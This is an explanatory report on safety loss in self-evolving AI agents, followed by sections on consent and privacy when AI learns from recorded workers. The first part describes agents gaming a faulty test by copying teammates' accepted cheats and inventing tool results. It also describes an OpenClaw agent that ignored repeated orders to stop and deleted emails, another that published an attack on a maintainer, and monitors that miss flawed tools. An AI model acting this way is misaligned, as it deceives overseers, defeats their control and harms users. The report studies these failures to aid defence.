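Shao and colleagues looked through the puzzles and solutions for one model and found nothing harmful. To see whether reinforcement learning was responsible for the decline in safety, they trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions instead. That model gave safe answers 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They suspect that the pressure to get better at a task weakens safety training, which may be shallow to begin with. The result fits that explanation,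 but it shows only that the damage can happen without reinforcement learning.

Some of the Absolute Zero models started from "base" versions, which haven't had the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. They were less safe to begin with, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a finished assistant. The AgentGen model is better evidence because it started from a version of Llama 3.1 that had received this training.

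SEAgent learns to operate a computer, and its success rate in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Some of the decline in an agent's safety score may reflect greater competence, because an agent that can barely use a computer can't do much damage with one. But competence alone doesn't explain why SEAgent also began carrying out harmful instructions that it had refused before and clicking on phishing sites that it had avoided.

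### Memories of successful work

The largest single drop in refusals came from an agent whose weights never changed. SE-Agent, running on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies in its prompt and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 87 of them (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%) before. Successful attacks, in which the agent produced the requested code, rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so the increase in actual harm was smaller than the fall in refusals suggests.

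To study the refund habit in a controlled way, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings and a new query. None of the seven models they tested did anything unsafe without the histories, but with them the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average. In one run that people also checked, the automatic judge counted 39 unsafe responses out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for GPT-5.

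In the most extreme example, a user reported having been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned high ratings in the past. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call an ambulance. It reasoned that the low ratings for sending people to hospital had probably come from patients who didn't need to go. The agent in the refund example doesn't make a similar check of who received the earlier refunds.

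The researchers wrote these histories to reward the wrong action, so the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often real work produces one. Their 100-round simulation suggests that such records can also arise without anyone designing them.

Memory may also make agents more likely to invent results. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks with tools that didn't work. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 60% of tasks without memories of earlier plans and in 70% with them. The difference is only three tasks, which could easily be chance.

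### Tools and workflows

An agent that writes a tool for one job may reuse it for another job where it is dangerous. Shao and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a tool to unpack an archive into a folder, then have to unpack another archive containing a file path designed to write outside that folder. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases the tool itself was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

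These results are harder to interpret than the ones for memory, because they don't include a comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task. Language models often write insecure code anyway, so reusing code may have added little risk. The clearest sign that reuse itself can do harm comes from an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

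Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time. But somebody has to plant such code, so this looks more like an attack that exploits self-evolution than like misevolution.

The model became less safe in the workflow experiment even though nobody had planted anything in it. AFlow searched over 20 rounds for the workflow that solved the most programming problems. It selected one in which the model makes three separate attempts and picks the best. The model's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

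Letting a model choose among three attempts is risky partly because it can make refusals rarer. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the model always picked an answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, or $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of the time. Attempts by the same model at the same request aren't independent, so this calculation can't fully explain the risk. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step also favoured more detailed answers, which for malicious code meant more harmful ones.

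### How much the repairs restored

Most of the fixes the researchers tried were one or two sentences of instructions. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as "references" rather than "rules" and to decide independently. For the workflow's selection step, the instruction was to avoid unsafe solutions.

| What the agent had learned | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After the repair | Share of the loss recovered |
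|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-fixing strategies | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Habits that had earned high ratings | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| A better workflow | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The instruction about memories recovered part of the lost safety without making the coding agent any worse at fixing bugs, but most of the loss remained. The agent solved 60% of a sample of 50 bugs with or without the instruction, up from 46% before it had any memories.

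After the researchers gave one Absolute Zero model a round of safety training on 1,000 examples, its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. If the test had 400 prompts, as one of theirs did, the gain is 13 more safe answers, which might be due to chance.

A warning worked much better against the planted code. When the researchers told agents to assess each project and refuse unsafe ones, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0%. It would be useful to know how many harmless projects it would also refuse. Shao and colleagues proposed scanning each tool an agent writes before adding it to the collection, and having a second model check the tool at every reuse, but they didn't test this.

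### Replications on other models

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Absolute Zero team) reports the same decline with different memory systems. The researchers let seven models collect experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful requests. On all three tests, every model carried out more of the harmful requests with this experience than without it. On one web-browsing test, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

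Longer prompts can make models behave worse, and memories make prompts longer. Zhao and colleagues tested whether length alone explained the effect by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 51% with the memories it had built up during use. So the content of the memories mattered, although nothing in them was harmful.

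They then read through the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Often the memory was a generic routine, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or an action like lighting a fire that is fine in one setting and dangerous in another. A collection of such memories contains many examples of completing tasks but none of when to decline them. In a minority of cases, the memory had only helped the model format its output correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it would previously have failed. These made up 38.9% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household setting, so an increase in unsafe responses doesn't always reflect a loss of caution.

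Das and colleagues tested newer models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna) acting as a personal assistant to a fictional user. They paired each evolving agent, which could revise its instructions, memory or tools, with a fixed agent that couldn't. A search procedure then rewrote the tasks to find cases where the evolving agent failed and the fixed one didn't. The evolving agents failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests and the fixed agents failed none, but the fixed agents' lack of failures mostly reflects how the tests were selected.

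Counting all the tasks tried during the search gives a fairer comparison. Evolving agents failed 1,105 of the 3,435 tasks (32%), and their partners failed 833 (24%). This probably still exaggerates the difference, because the search was designed to make the evolving agent fail. Only the evolving agent failed on 514 tasks, and only the partner failed on 242, so learning sometimes made an agent safer.

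In the selected tests, agents that could change their tools failed most often, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for those that changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller requested it, so any later task that used the tool without that request would expose them.

### Learning to cheat from teammates

Agents increasingly work in teams, where they can pick up habits from one another's work as well as their own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

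Agents running on the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every cheat was original, so the agents weren't copying code.

Approval was part of the reason. In one experiment, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat also showed the others that passing was possible. Catching a cheat therefore doesn't undo its influence if other agents can still read it.

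Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

It's less clear that the agents had learned anything lasting. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Unlike the strategies that SE-Agent saved, the influence mostly disappeared when the conversation ended.

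Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task. In the teams that started with an empty record, a third of agents cheated in the first round, largely because their instructions told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents also cheated without a planted example at Google DeepMind, where 100 of them were working on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a hole in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints, but nobody was monitoring the complaint box, as skybrian pointed out on the forum Tildes.

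Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception in Vaid's study, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So not every model is susceptible, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer who tests each agent alone would miss most of this. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise argues from real incidents that safety in single agents often doesn't carry over to groups.

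### Two cases from OpenClaw users

Reports from people who run agents on their own computers are more realistic than these experiments, but it's much harder to tell what caused what. The best-known report is from Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta and whose agent began deleting her emails. In February 2026, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and by her account the agent lost the instruction to wait only because her real inbox was so large.

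The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the exchange that followed, in which Yue told the agent several times within a few minutes to stop, but it carried on. She told followers in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that she had to run to the computer, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake". Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails.

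The lost instruction would explain why the agent began, but not why it ignored orders to stop. Yue wasn't sure of the full cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one. The case is also a doubtful example of misevolution, because the agent became less safe by losing a good instruction from its memory, not by learning a bad lesson from experience.

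In the other case, an agent may have rewritten its own character. "MJ Rathbun" was an OpenClaw agent that contributed code to open-source projects. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected its code, the agent published an article attacking him. Its configuration file, SOUL.md, included the line "Don't stand down". daily.dev's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?* states as fact that the agent had modified this file to be more aggressive.

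The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They couldn't say which model had added or changed some of the lines, and assumed the file had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on the Longterm Wiki, they had also been switching between models from several companies, and left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

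Without dated copies of the file, nobody can establish who wrote the line or when. Even if the agent wrote it, the line may not have caused the article. Someone could test this by giving the same models the same rejection, with and without the line, and counting how often they respond with an attack. A similar report, about the agent whose nightly job added instructions to its behaviour file, does describe how those instructions got there.

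### Whether the decline is inherent

Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters and had the highest failure rate of the three models that Das and colleagues tested, so small or outdated models can't be the whole explanation. Better safety training seems to help, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the safest of Zhao and colleagues' seven models at web browsing after learning. But Claude still became less safe than it was before.

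The way agents select experience is a more convincing cause. These agents keep what helped them finish tasks, and they rarely get credit for correctly declining one. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience. When the agents' memories included refusals of those tasks, harmful behaviour rose much less, even if the memories also included harmful tasks they had completed. But the agents then began refusing harmless requests as well, possibly because they had learned from the refusals without learning when to refuse.

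That trade-off may be avoidable. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a method in which an agent uses evidence about safety from its completed tasks to update its safety instructions and skills, and also trains the model itself. On a four-billion-parameter model, the method cut successful attacks to about a third and slightly raised performance on ordinary tasks, from 59.79% to 61.86%. The attacks came from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Resisting hidden instructions is a different skill from refusing a bad request after months of praise for saying yes, so we don't yet know whether the method would prevent the refund habit.

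Another option is to let the agent learn and try to catch the harmful results. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it responds. On Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten of the failures caused by changed instructions or memories, but only 54.8% of those caused by changed tools. When an agent calls a flawed tool that it wrote weeks ago, its reasoning can look harmless, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning won't see the flaw in the tool's code.

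## What counts as consent from the people agents learn from

A customer who gives five stars for a refund may be teaching a service agent to hand out more refunds, probably without knowing it. Other people teach AI systems more directly, through a camera or program that records them at work. The skills they demonstrate may later let a machine do their job, so they have a strong interest in knowing what the recording is for and in being able to refuse.

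### Copying, watching and asking

The simplest way for a system to learn from a person is imitation, as in the robots that learn from recordings of somebody steering them. With $o_t$ for what the person saw at each moment and $a_t$ for what they did, training adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to achieve

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t).$$

Computer work suits this method well because a screenshot serves as the observation and the next click or keystroke as the action. A company that wants an agent to use software therefore has a reason to record both.

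Video of physical work is harder to use. It shows a hand moving but contains no motor commands, and a robot's gripper may have only two fingers. Fortune journalist Wen Shao (not the Shao of the misevolution study) reported in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) that developers still have to work out how to turn observed movements into actions that suit the robot's body. An Nvidia product director told Shao that human video is most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation.

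Some research agents choose their own teachers. In 2012, Sao Mai Nguyen and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer described a robot that decides what to practise, whether to practise alone or imitate one of several teachers, and which one to imitate. They called the approach socially guided intrinsic motivation. The robot tracks how much progress it makes with each teacher and favours whichever is helping most. It also decides when to ask for help, unlike in the guided play that Sigaud and colleagues proposed, where the tutor decides when to step in.

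Suppose the kitchen robot is learning to fold towels. Recently, its success rate has risen by 1 percentage point with each solo attempt, 6 with each demonstration from its owner and 8 with each demonstration from the lodger. To stop the robot pestering people, its designer has set a penalty of 1 for a solo attempt, 2 for asking the owner and 4 for asking the lodger, who works nights. The robot divides progress by penalty, gets 1, 3 and 2, and so asks the owner. If the penalties had been equal, it would have woken the lodger. The lodger's wishes affect the choice only if somebody has included them in the penalties.

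Outside the laboratory, companies rather than agents mostly decide whom to record. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, sells first-person video for training robots. Its customers ask for particular kinds of footage, such as close-ups from the wrist that show exactly when a hand touches an object. The people who choose the demonstrators could therefore ask their permission first.

### What valid consent requires

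Researchers who experiment on people have had to think about permission for much longer. In the Belmont Report of 1979, a US commission on research ethics asked that subjects receive information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Data-protection law in Europe and elsewhere adds a specific purpose and the ability to withdraw. Applied to someone whose work a company wants to record, the conditions are:

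- Disclosure: the company tells the person what it will record, who will receive the recording and what they will do with it.
- Understanding: the person grasps what this means for them.
- Voluntariness: the person can refuse without losing something they can't afford to lose, such as their job.
- A specific purpose: the person agrees to a particular use, so a new use needs new permission.
- Withdrawal: the person can stop later, and can ideally have the company stop using what it has already recorded.

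### Head cameras in Indian garment factories

In late March and early April 2026, workers at two garment factories in Delhi's industrial belt wore small cameras on their heads for two weeks. A startup called Egolab.AI ran the trial to collect footage for training AI. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), which first appeared on openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 of the workers, who had not been told the trial's real purpose.

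They instead heard different explanations depending on whom they asked. At one factory, HR staff said that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. An HR manager there admitted that senior management hadn't explained the cameras, so the staff told workers that the footage would train other workers. Some supervisors wouldn't answer at all.

At the other factory, a young tailor's supervisor told him the cameras were for "training". This was literally true, but he had no way of knowing that the footage might be used to train a robot. When he learned this, he said he would have preferred not to wear the camera. His answer matters because a company might say that the missing information would have made no difference.

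Some of his counterparts at the first factory worked out the project's real purpose. They opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands, their work and their conversations. A manager recalled workers correcting the official explanation with "No, sir, it's for AI". They understood the project better than the people explaining it, but they hadn't consented, because they still had to wear the cameras.

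In a pitch to manufacturers, Egolab wrote that "workers opt in voluntarily" and "can withdraw anytime". One woman told the reporters that the camera hurt her head and she kept removing it, but her supervisor repeatedly asked her to put it back on. The reporters asked for comment from Egolab, from Build AI, which had bought it, and from the factory owners, Pearl Apparel and Pearl Global, but none of them replied.

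The workers eventually withdrew, in effect, by taking the cameras off to go to the toilet and not putting them back on, or by removing them so often that the footage was useless. According to a manager, nobody wore one for a full eight-hour shift. The trial stopped after two weeks, but taking off the cameras didn't affect the clips Egolab already had.

*Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* (Pasi, 2026) summarises an investigation of Egolab by the Indian news site Scroll. Some workers told Scroll they had to wear the cameras so that the company could monitor how they spent their hours. There were no written agreements, nobody asked for explicit verbal consent, and none of the workers interviewed got extra pay for the commercial use of the recordings.

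The monitoring explanation was partly true, because Egolab offered factories free efficiency reports based on the same footage. A sample report included the complaint that "51% of idle time is socialising". But a worker who accepted being monitored had not agreed to the footage also being used as a dataset. As Pasi puts it, the same work now produces two things of value, a garment for the employer and a dataset for a different market.

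Twenty interviews can't establish what happened to every Indian factory worker wearing such a camera, and DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) puts their number in the thousands. However, a Guardian investigation, as summarised by the labour-rights network GoodElectronics, also found that many workers were not fully informed, so a misunderstanding at two factories is an unlikely explanation. The practice also continued after the Delhi trial. In October, *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reported on factory workers with GoPro cameras.

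### When the household agrees

Pronto, an Indian company whose app sends domestic workers to people's homes, ran a pilot in which the workers wore cameras to film the housework for AI training. The company says customers could choose whether to allow this. But Pasi writes that the worker who wore the camera "appears largely absent from the consent architecture". India's IT ministry was examining the pilot in August 2026.

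A household can agree to have a camera in its kitchen, but it can't consent for a worker whose hands and methods the camera records. Its agreement may even make it harder for the worker to object, because objecting would then disappoint both the household and the company that assigns the worker's next job.

Asking only the worker would leave out the family, whose home is in every shot. The practical approach is to ask both separately, starting with the worker before any customer is involved, so that the worker can refuse without disappointing one.

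### Filming chores for pay

Gig workers who film themselves usually know that the footage is for training AI. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes an Indian housewife, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. She earns just over two dollars per hour of video. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes a San Francisco staffing company that pays shopkeepers to wear head cameras, which also film their customers.

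These arrangements do better than the factories on disclosure and voluntariness. A shop owner has no supervisor to insist on the camera, and someone filming at home can stop.

Contributors learn less about what their footage will be used for. Memories.ai told Shao that its network had recorded more than a million hours of first-person video in one month, and that its customers include three of the top five AI laboratories. It wouldn't name them, citing non-disclosure agreements. So a contributor can know that the footage will train robots, but not whose robots or what work they will do. Someone happy to help train a kitchen robot may feel differently about a warehouse robot or a military one, and can't tell from the task description "make coffee" which of them the footage will train.

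The pay also raises a question about voluntariness. Before a round of strikes in April, the tailor in Delhi earned about £115 a month. If he worked 26 eight-hour days, that was roughly 55 pence an hour, so Sriramyachandra's rate for an hour of video is more than twice what he earned for an hour of sewing, though an hour of usable video may take longer than an hour to produce. Research ethicists' worry about payments so attractive that people stop weighing the risks seems doubtful here, since two dollars is a small sum and people routinely take jobs for money. The larger risk is that robots will reduce the demand for cooks and cleaners, and it falls mostly on people who never made a recording. Sriramyachandra's consent to the use of her own videos doesn't cover them.

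### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta told its employees much more than the factories told theirs, but still faced a months-long dispute about consent. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' work computers and take some screenshots. The company said its agents needed real examples of how people use computers, such as how they navigate a dropdown menu. Employees could help just by doing their daily work. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) also reported that the company promised to use the data for no other purpose.

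When a Meta employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* adds that Meta couldn't run the program on its European employees' computers because of privacy and labour protections there. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

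Bosworth had also described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. That purpose is compatible with teaching agents to use dropdown menus, but it is much broader. An employee who would gladly help agents learn to use menus might not want to help them take over most of the work.

Employees started a petition against collecting any such data for AI training. In *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, they called the practice non-consensual and complained that executives had a selective opt-out. In mid-May, about a week before the layoffs, staff at several US offices found flyers calling the program an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported that the flyers cited the US law on workers' right to organise, and that colleagues in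 the UK had begun a union drive.

More than 1,500 people had signed by June, when Meta made some concessions. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. The grounds for exemption in heise's *After protests* are handling sensitive content, expecting bandwidth problems at home and having little access to power while travelling for work; they don't include simply not wanting to take part.

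The data was then exposed, though only within the company. On 18 June, Meta discovered that anyone on its staff could open some of what the program had collected, including private conversations and performance data. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Meta put a fix in place within four hours, but it didn't hold. Meta suspended the program on 22 June, and *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported the suspension the next day. A spokesperson said there was no indication that employees had improperly accessed anything. Bosworth later explained that a researcher working with the data had put it somewhere it wasn't supposed to be, according to Econdash's *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes*.

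Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the most recent account of the program's status, reports that as of mid-September it was suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it returned. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on it.

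One defence of the original policy is that employers don't normally need consent to keep what people produce on company time and company laptops, such as an engineer's code. Mark Zuckerberg instead defended it at a staff meeting by saying that models improve by seeing skilled people at work (Quartz, 2026). That explains why the data is valuable to Meta but doesn't show that employees agreed to provide it.

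The comparison with code is better, but it is imperfect because engineers are hired to deliver code, while the recordings capture how they work, including hesitations and shortcuts that a successor would otherwise take months to pick up. Meta wanted the recordings so that it could build something that could do the engineers' work. Most people who took the job before 2026 would not have expected to be recorded for this purpose. Meta would have a stronger case if it had put this in the contract and let people decide whether to sign.

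The 30-minute pause was a weak form of withdrawal. It let employees keep a tax return out of new recordings, but it didn't remove anything from earlier ones. Deleting those recordings would not have fully withdrawn their data if Meta had already trained a model on them, and employees can't tell whether it did unless Meta says how it used the data.

An optional program would be an improvement, although people who fear for their jobs may not feel free to decline. Meta could make refusal safer by hiding the list of participants from managers.

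### Consent to a purpose that nobody knows yet

Egolab and Meta could both have stated a purpose accurately, whether or not they did. That seems impossible when an agent chooses its own learning goals, because it has no fixed purpose that anyone could state beforehand. If consent has to be for a stated purpose, then consent given beforehand can't cover what the agent later learns.

The owner of the kitchen robot might let it film them cooking so that it can learn to cook. In one video, the owner takes a key from behind the flour and opens the locked cupboard. Months later, the robot chooses opening the cupboard as its next goal. It finds the key's location by searching its old videos, without recording anything new. The owner agreed to the filming, but not to the robot using it to learn how to open the cupboard.

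But the second premise mixes up two kinds of purpose. The company that makes the robot can state its own purpose, which is to build a robot that decides for itself what to learn from its owner. An owner can accept or refuse that. But the company can't list the things the robot will go on to learn, so the argument depends on whether someone can give specific consent to an unknown list.

Some agents choose from a known list of goals. The agent in Little-Zoo chose among 25,000 goals, all of which its designers had defined before it started. A company with an agent like that could publish the whole list, and people who consented to all of it would have consented to whatever the agent chose. Few people would read 25,000 entries, so the company would have to group them into categories that people could understand, such as "growing plants" and "raising animals". If an agent writes new goals in language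 or code, the company can't list them all in advance, so it is much harder to argue that people have consented to them.

This problem also arises with models that never choose their own goals. A company that trains a general-purpose robot model on a million hours of video doesn't know everything the model will end up doing, which suggests that consent was already a problem before self-directed agents came along. But when a company finds a new use for old recordings, a person decides to go ahead and could first ask the people in them. An agent may find a new use with nobody involved, so there is no obvious moment for anyone to ask.

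Self-direction can sometimes help with consent. A robot that chooses its own teachers asks for a demonstration because it is working on a particular task, and it could name that task when it asks: "Please show me how to fold this towel." This purpose is much more specific than any Memories.ai could give its contributors, and the owner can say no on the spot. The consent problem returns if the robot keeps the video and uses it for something else.

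### Broader, renewed and collective agreement

A company could ask for consent to a range of purposes. Biobanks, which store tissue samples for medical research, have done this for years. Donors agree to general kinds of future research, and an ethics committee usually reviews each new study. An owner might similarly agree to "anything to do with cooking and cleaning, but nothing to do with locks, medicines or money".

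Consent to a range of tasks works best when the range has definite exclusions and somebody enforces them. A range such as "to improve our AI" excludes almost nothing. Even a careful range limits only the tasks, so a robot that learned to open stiff jars from cooking videos might also be able to open medicine bottles. Consent to a range therefore makes sense only if somebody keeps checking what the agent can do.

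Another possibility is to ask again whenever the agent takes up a goal outside the range. This would be easy in the cupboard example, because the owner lives with the robot. It would be much harder with the garment workers, because the camera team left after two weeks. A company that wants to ask people again also has to know which recordings are theirs, so it can't fully anonymise the recordings.

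People also get tired of being asked. If an agent came up with twenty new goals a day, its owner would soon approve them without reading them. Asking once a month about whole groups of goals would be more realistic, provided the agent waited for the answer. Some people will also say no. If 2% of the remaining demonstrators dropped out at each renewal, only $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$ would be left after fifty renewals. The company would have to stop using the recordings of everyone who refused. This is simple if the agent looks recordings up when it needs them, but expensive if they are already in its weights. A company that expects to renew consent therefore has a reason to keep what its agent learns from people in a form it can delete.

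Collective bargaining addresses the imbalance of power that makes individual consent at work doubtful. A thousand tailors who refuse cameras together can stop production, while one who refuses alone risks losing the job. A union can also hire experts to find out what the recordings are for, and it will still represent the workers when the agent starts learning something new. Caitrin Lynch, an anthropologist quoted by The India Forum, suggests that technologists start by asking workers what technology they would welcome.

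The evidence that collective action works is mixed. In Delhi, widespread refusal to wear the cameras probably helped end the trial, but the trial also coincided with strikes over pay. Meta added the pause button after the petition, but the suspension came only after the data exposure. The 1,800 people who signed were between 2% and 3% of the workforce, and a recognised union would have had more leverage. Collective bargaining does little for people who film alone at home for an app, and a majority that accepts cameras in return for higher wages would be deciding for colleagues who object. A union could instead negotiate the terms and leave each worker free to decline.

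Some people propose payment as the answer to these problems, but the garment workers in Delhi each got only a carton of mango drink. The India Forum cites an estimate that robotics companies may spend over $1.5 billion on between 100 million and a billion hours of footage in the next three years, or roughly $1.50 to $15 an hour.

But people can be paid without knowing what their recordings are for. A tailor could get $15 an hour and still believe the cameras were for training new colleagues. It is also hard to agree on a fair price for a recording whose uses are unknown, because a clip that teaches a robot one stitch is worth less than one it will draw on for years. A share of later earnings would handle that better than a flat fee, but the company usually can't trace which recordings an agent learned from once thousands of people's habits have gone into the same weights.

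## Privacy when agents learn by watching people

Whether a person agreed to a recording doesn't determine how much privacy they lose. Babiloni (2026), in *Tu robot aspirador sabe algo más que aspirar*, an article on robot vacuum cleaners' privacy policies, describes a picture of a woman on the toilet that was taken by a test version of a Roomba vacuum and appeared on Facebook in 2020. The manufacturer, iRobot, later told MIT Technology Review that the people testing these machines had signed agreements to send it video for training. Workers hired to label the pictures posted some of them online. If iRobot's account is right, somebody in that home had consented to the recording, though perhaps not the woman, and nobody had consented to the picture being posted on Facebook.

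*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes the opposite case. The researchers filmed passengers stepping around two cleaning robots at a large European airport without asking their permission. But stepping around a robot revealed nothing private about the passengers, who were already in full view of strangers and the airport's own cameras. The researchers also blurred faces in the published clips.

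Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications and found three kinds of worry about privacy: bystanders' consent, a robot's constant presence in private spaces, and aggressive data collection. Getting everyone's consent would settle only the first.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for both cases. Under this theory, privacy is intact when information flows as the norms of its setting allow. Judging a flow requires knowing who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A family doctor can properly tell a liver specialist, in confidence, about a patient's drinking habits. Giving the same information to the patient's employer would violate the patient's privacy because the employer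 is not an appropriate recipient.

In the Roomba case, the recipient and the terms of sharing changed when the picture moved from a labelling job to Facebook. At the airport, the researchers saw roughly what any other traveller could see, although a recording lasts longer than a glance. Consent is one possible term of sharing, and it can make an unusual flow of information acceptable, but many flows are fine without it.

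The theory is especially useful for a robot that learns in one home and works in another. *On Bringing Robots Home* describes an early system of this kind. The researchers collected 13 hours of demonstrations in 22 New York homes and trained a model on them. In a new home, the robot needed five minutes of demonstrations and fifteen minutes of further training to learn a task. It succeeded 81% of the time across 109 tasks in ten homes.

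A human cleaner with several clients is a good guide to what a robot may carry over from one home to another. The cleaner may use a trick for stiff drawers in every flat, but shouldn't tell one client where another keeps her antidepressants. A robot respects the same norm if it carries over the technique but not the location of the antidepressants. The comparison doesn't extend to data sent to the robot's manufacturer, because a cleaner doesn't normally send video of the flat to head office.

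*For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) builds on a distinction between what a robot senses, how it interprets this, and what it shares. In the experiment, a robot tutor gave 40 people rude feedback on their Japanese while a stranger sat nearby. The robot read the feedback aloud to half of them. For the rest, it looked for the stranger, turned away and showed the feedback silently on its screen. People rated the silent version as more aware of privacy, but it was unclear whether they felt any less embarrassed.

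The robot had to collect more data about people before it could limit what it shared. It took 50 samples of the learner's face and posture to distinguish the learner from other people, then swept its camera around the room. Nilgar and colleagues processed the images on a local computer and erased the learner's profile afterwards. If a company kept those profiles, the robot would still reveal less to people in the room, but the company would build up a file on everyone who had been there.

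### What a recording reveals

A video of someone making breakfast contains at least four kinds of information, and blurring faces affects them very differently.

| Information | Example | After blurring faces |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A face reflected in the oven door, a name on an envelope | The face is hidden, but the name, a voice or a tattoo may not be |
| Habits | Gets up at 5:40, takes two tablets, drinks before work | Unchanged |
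| Other people present | A child at the table, a guest who stayed the night | Harder to name, but still visibly there |
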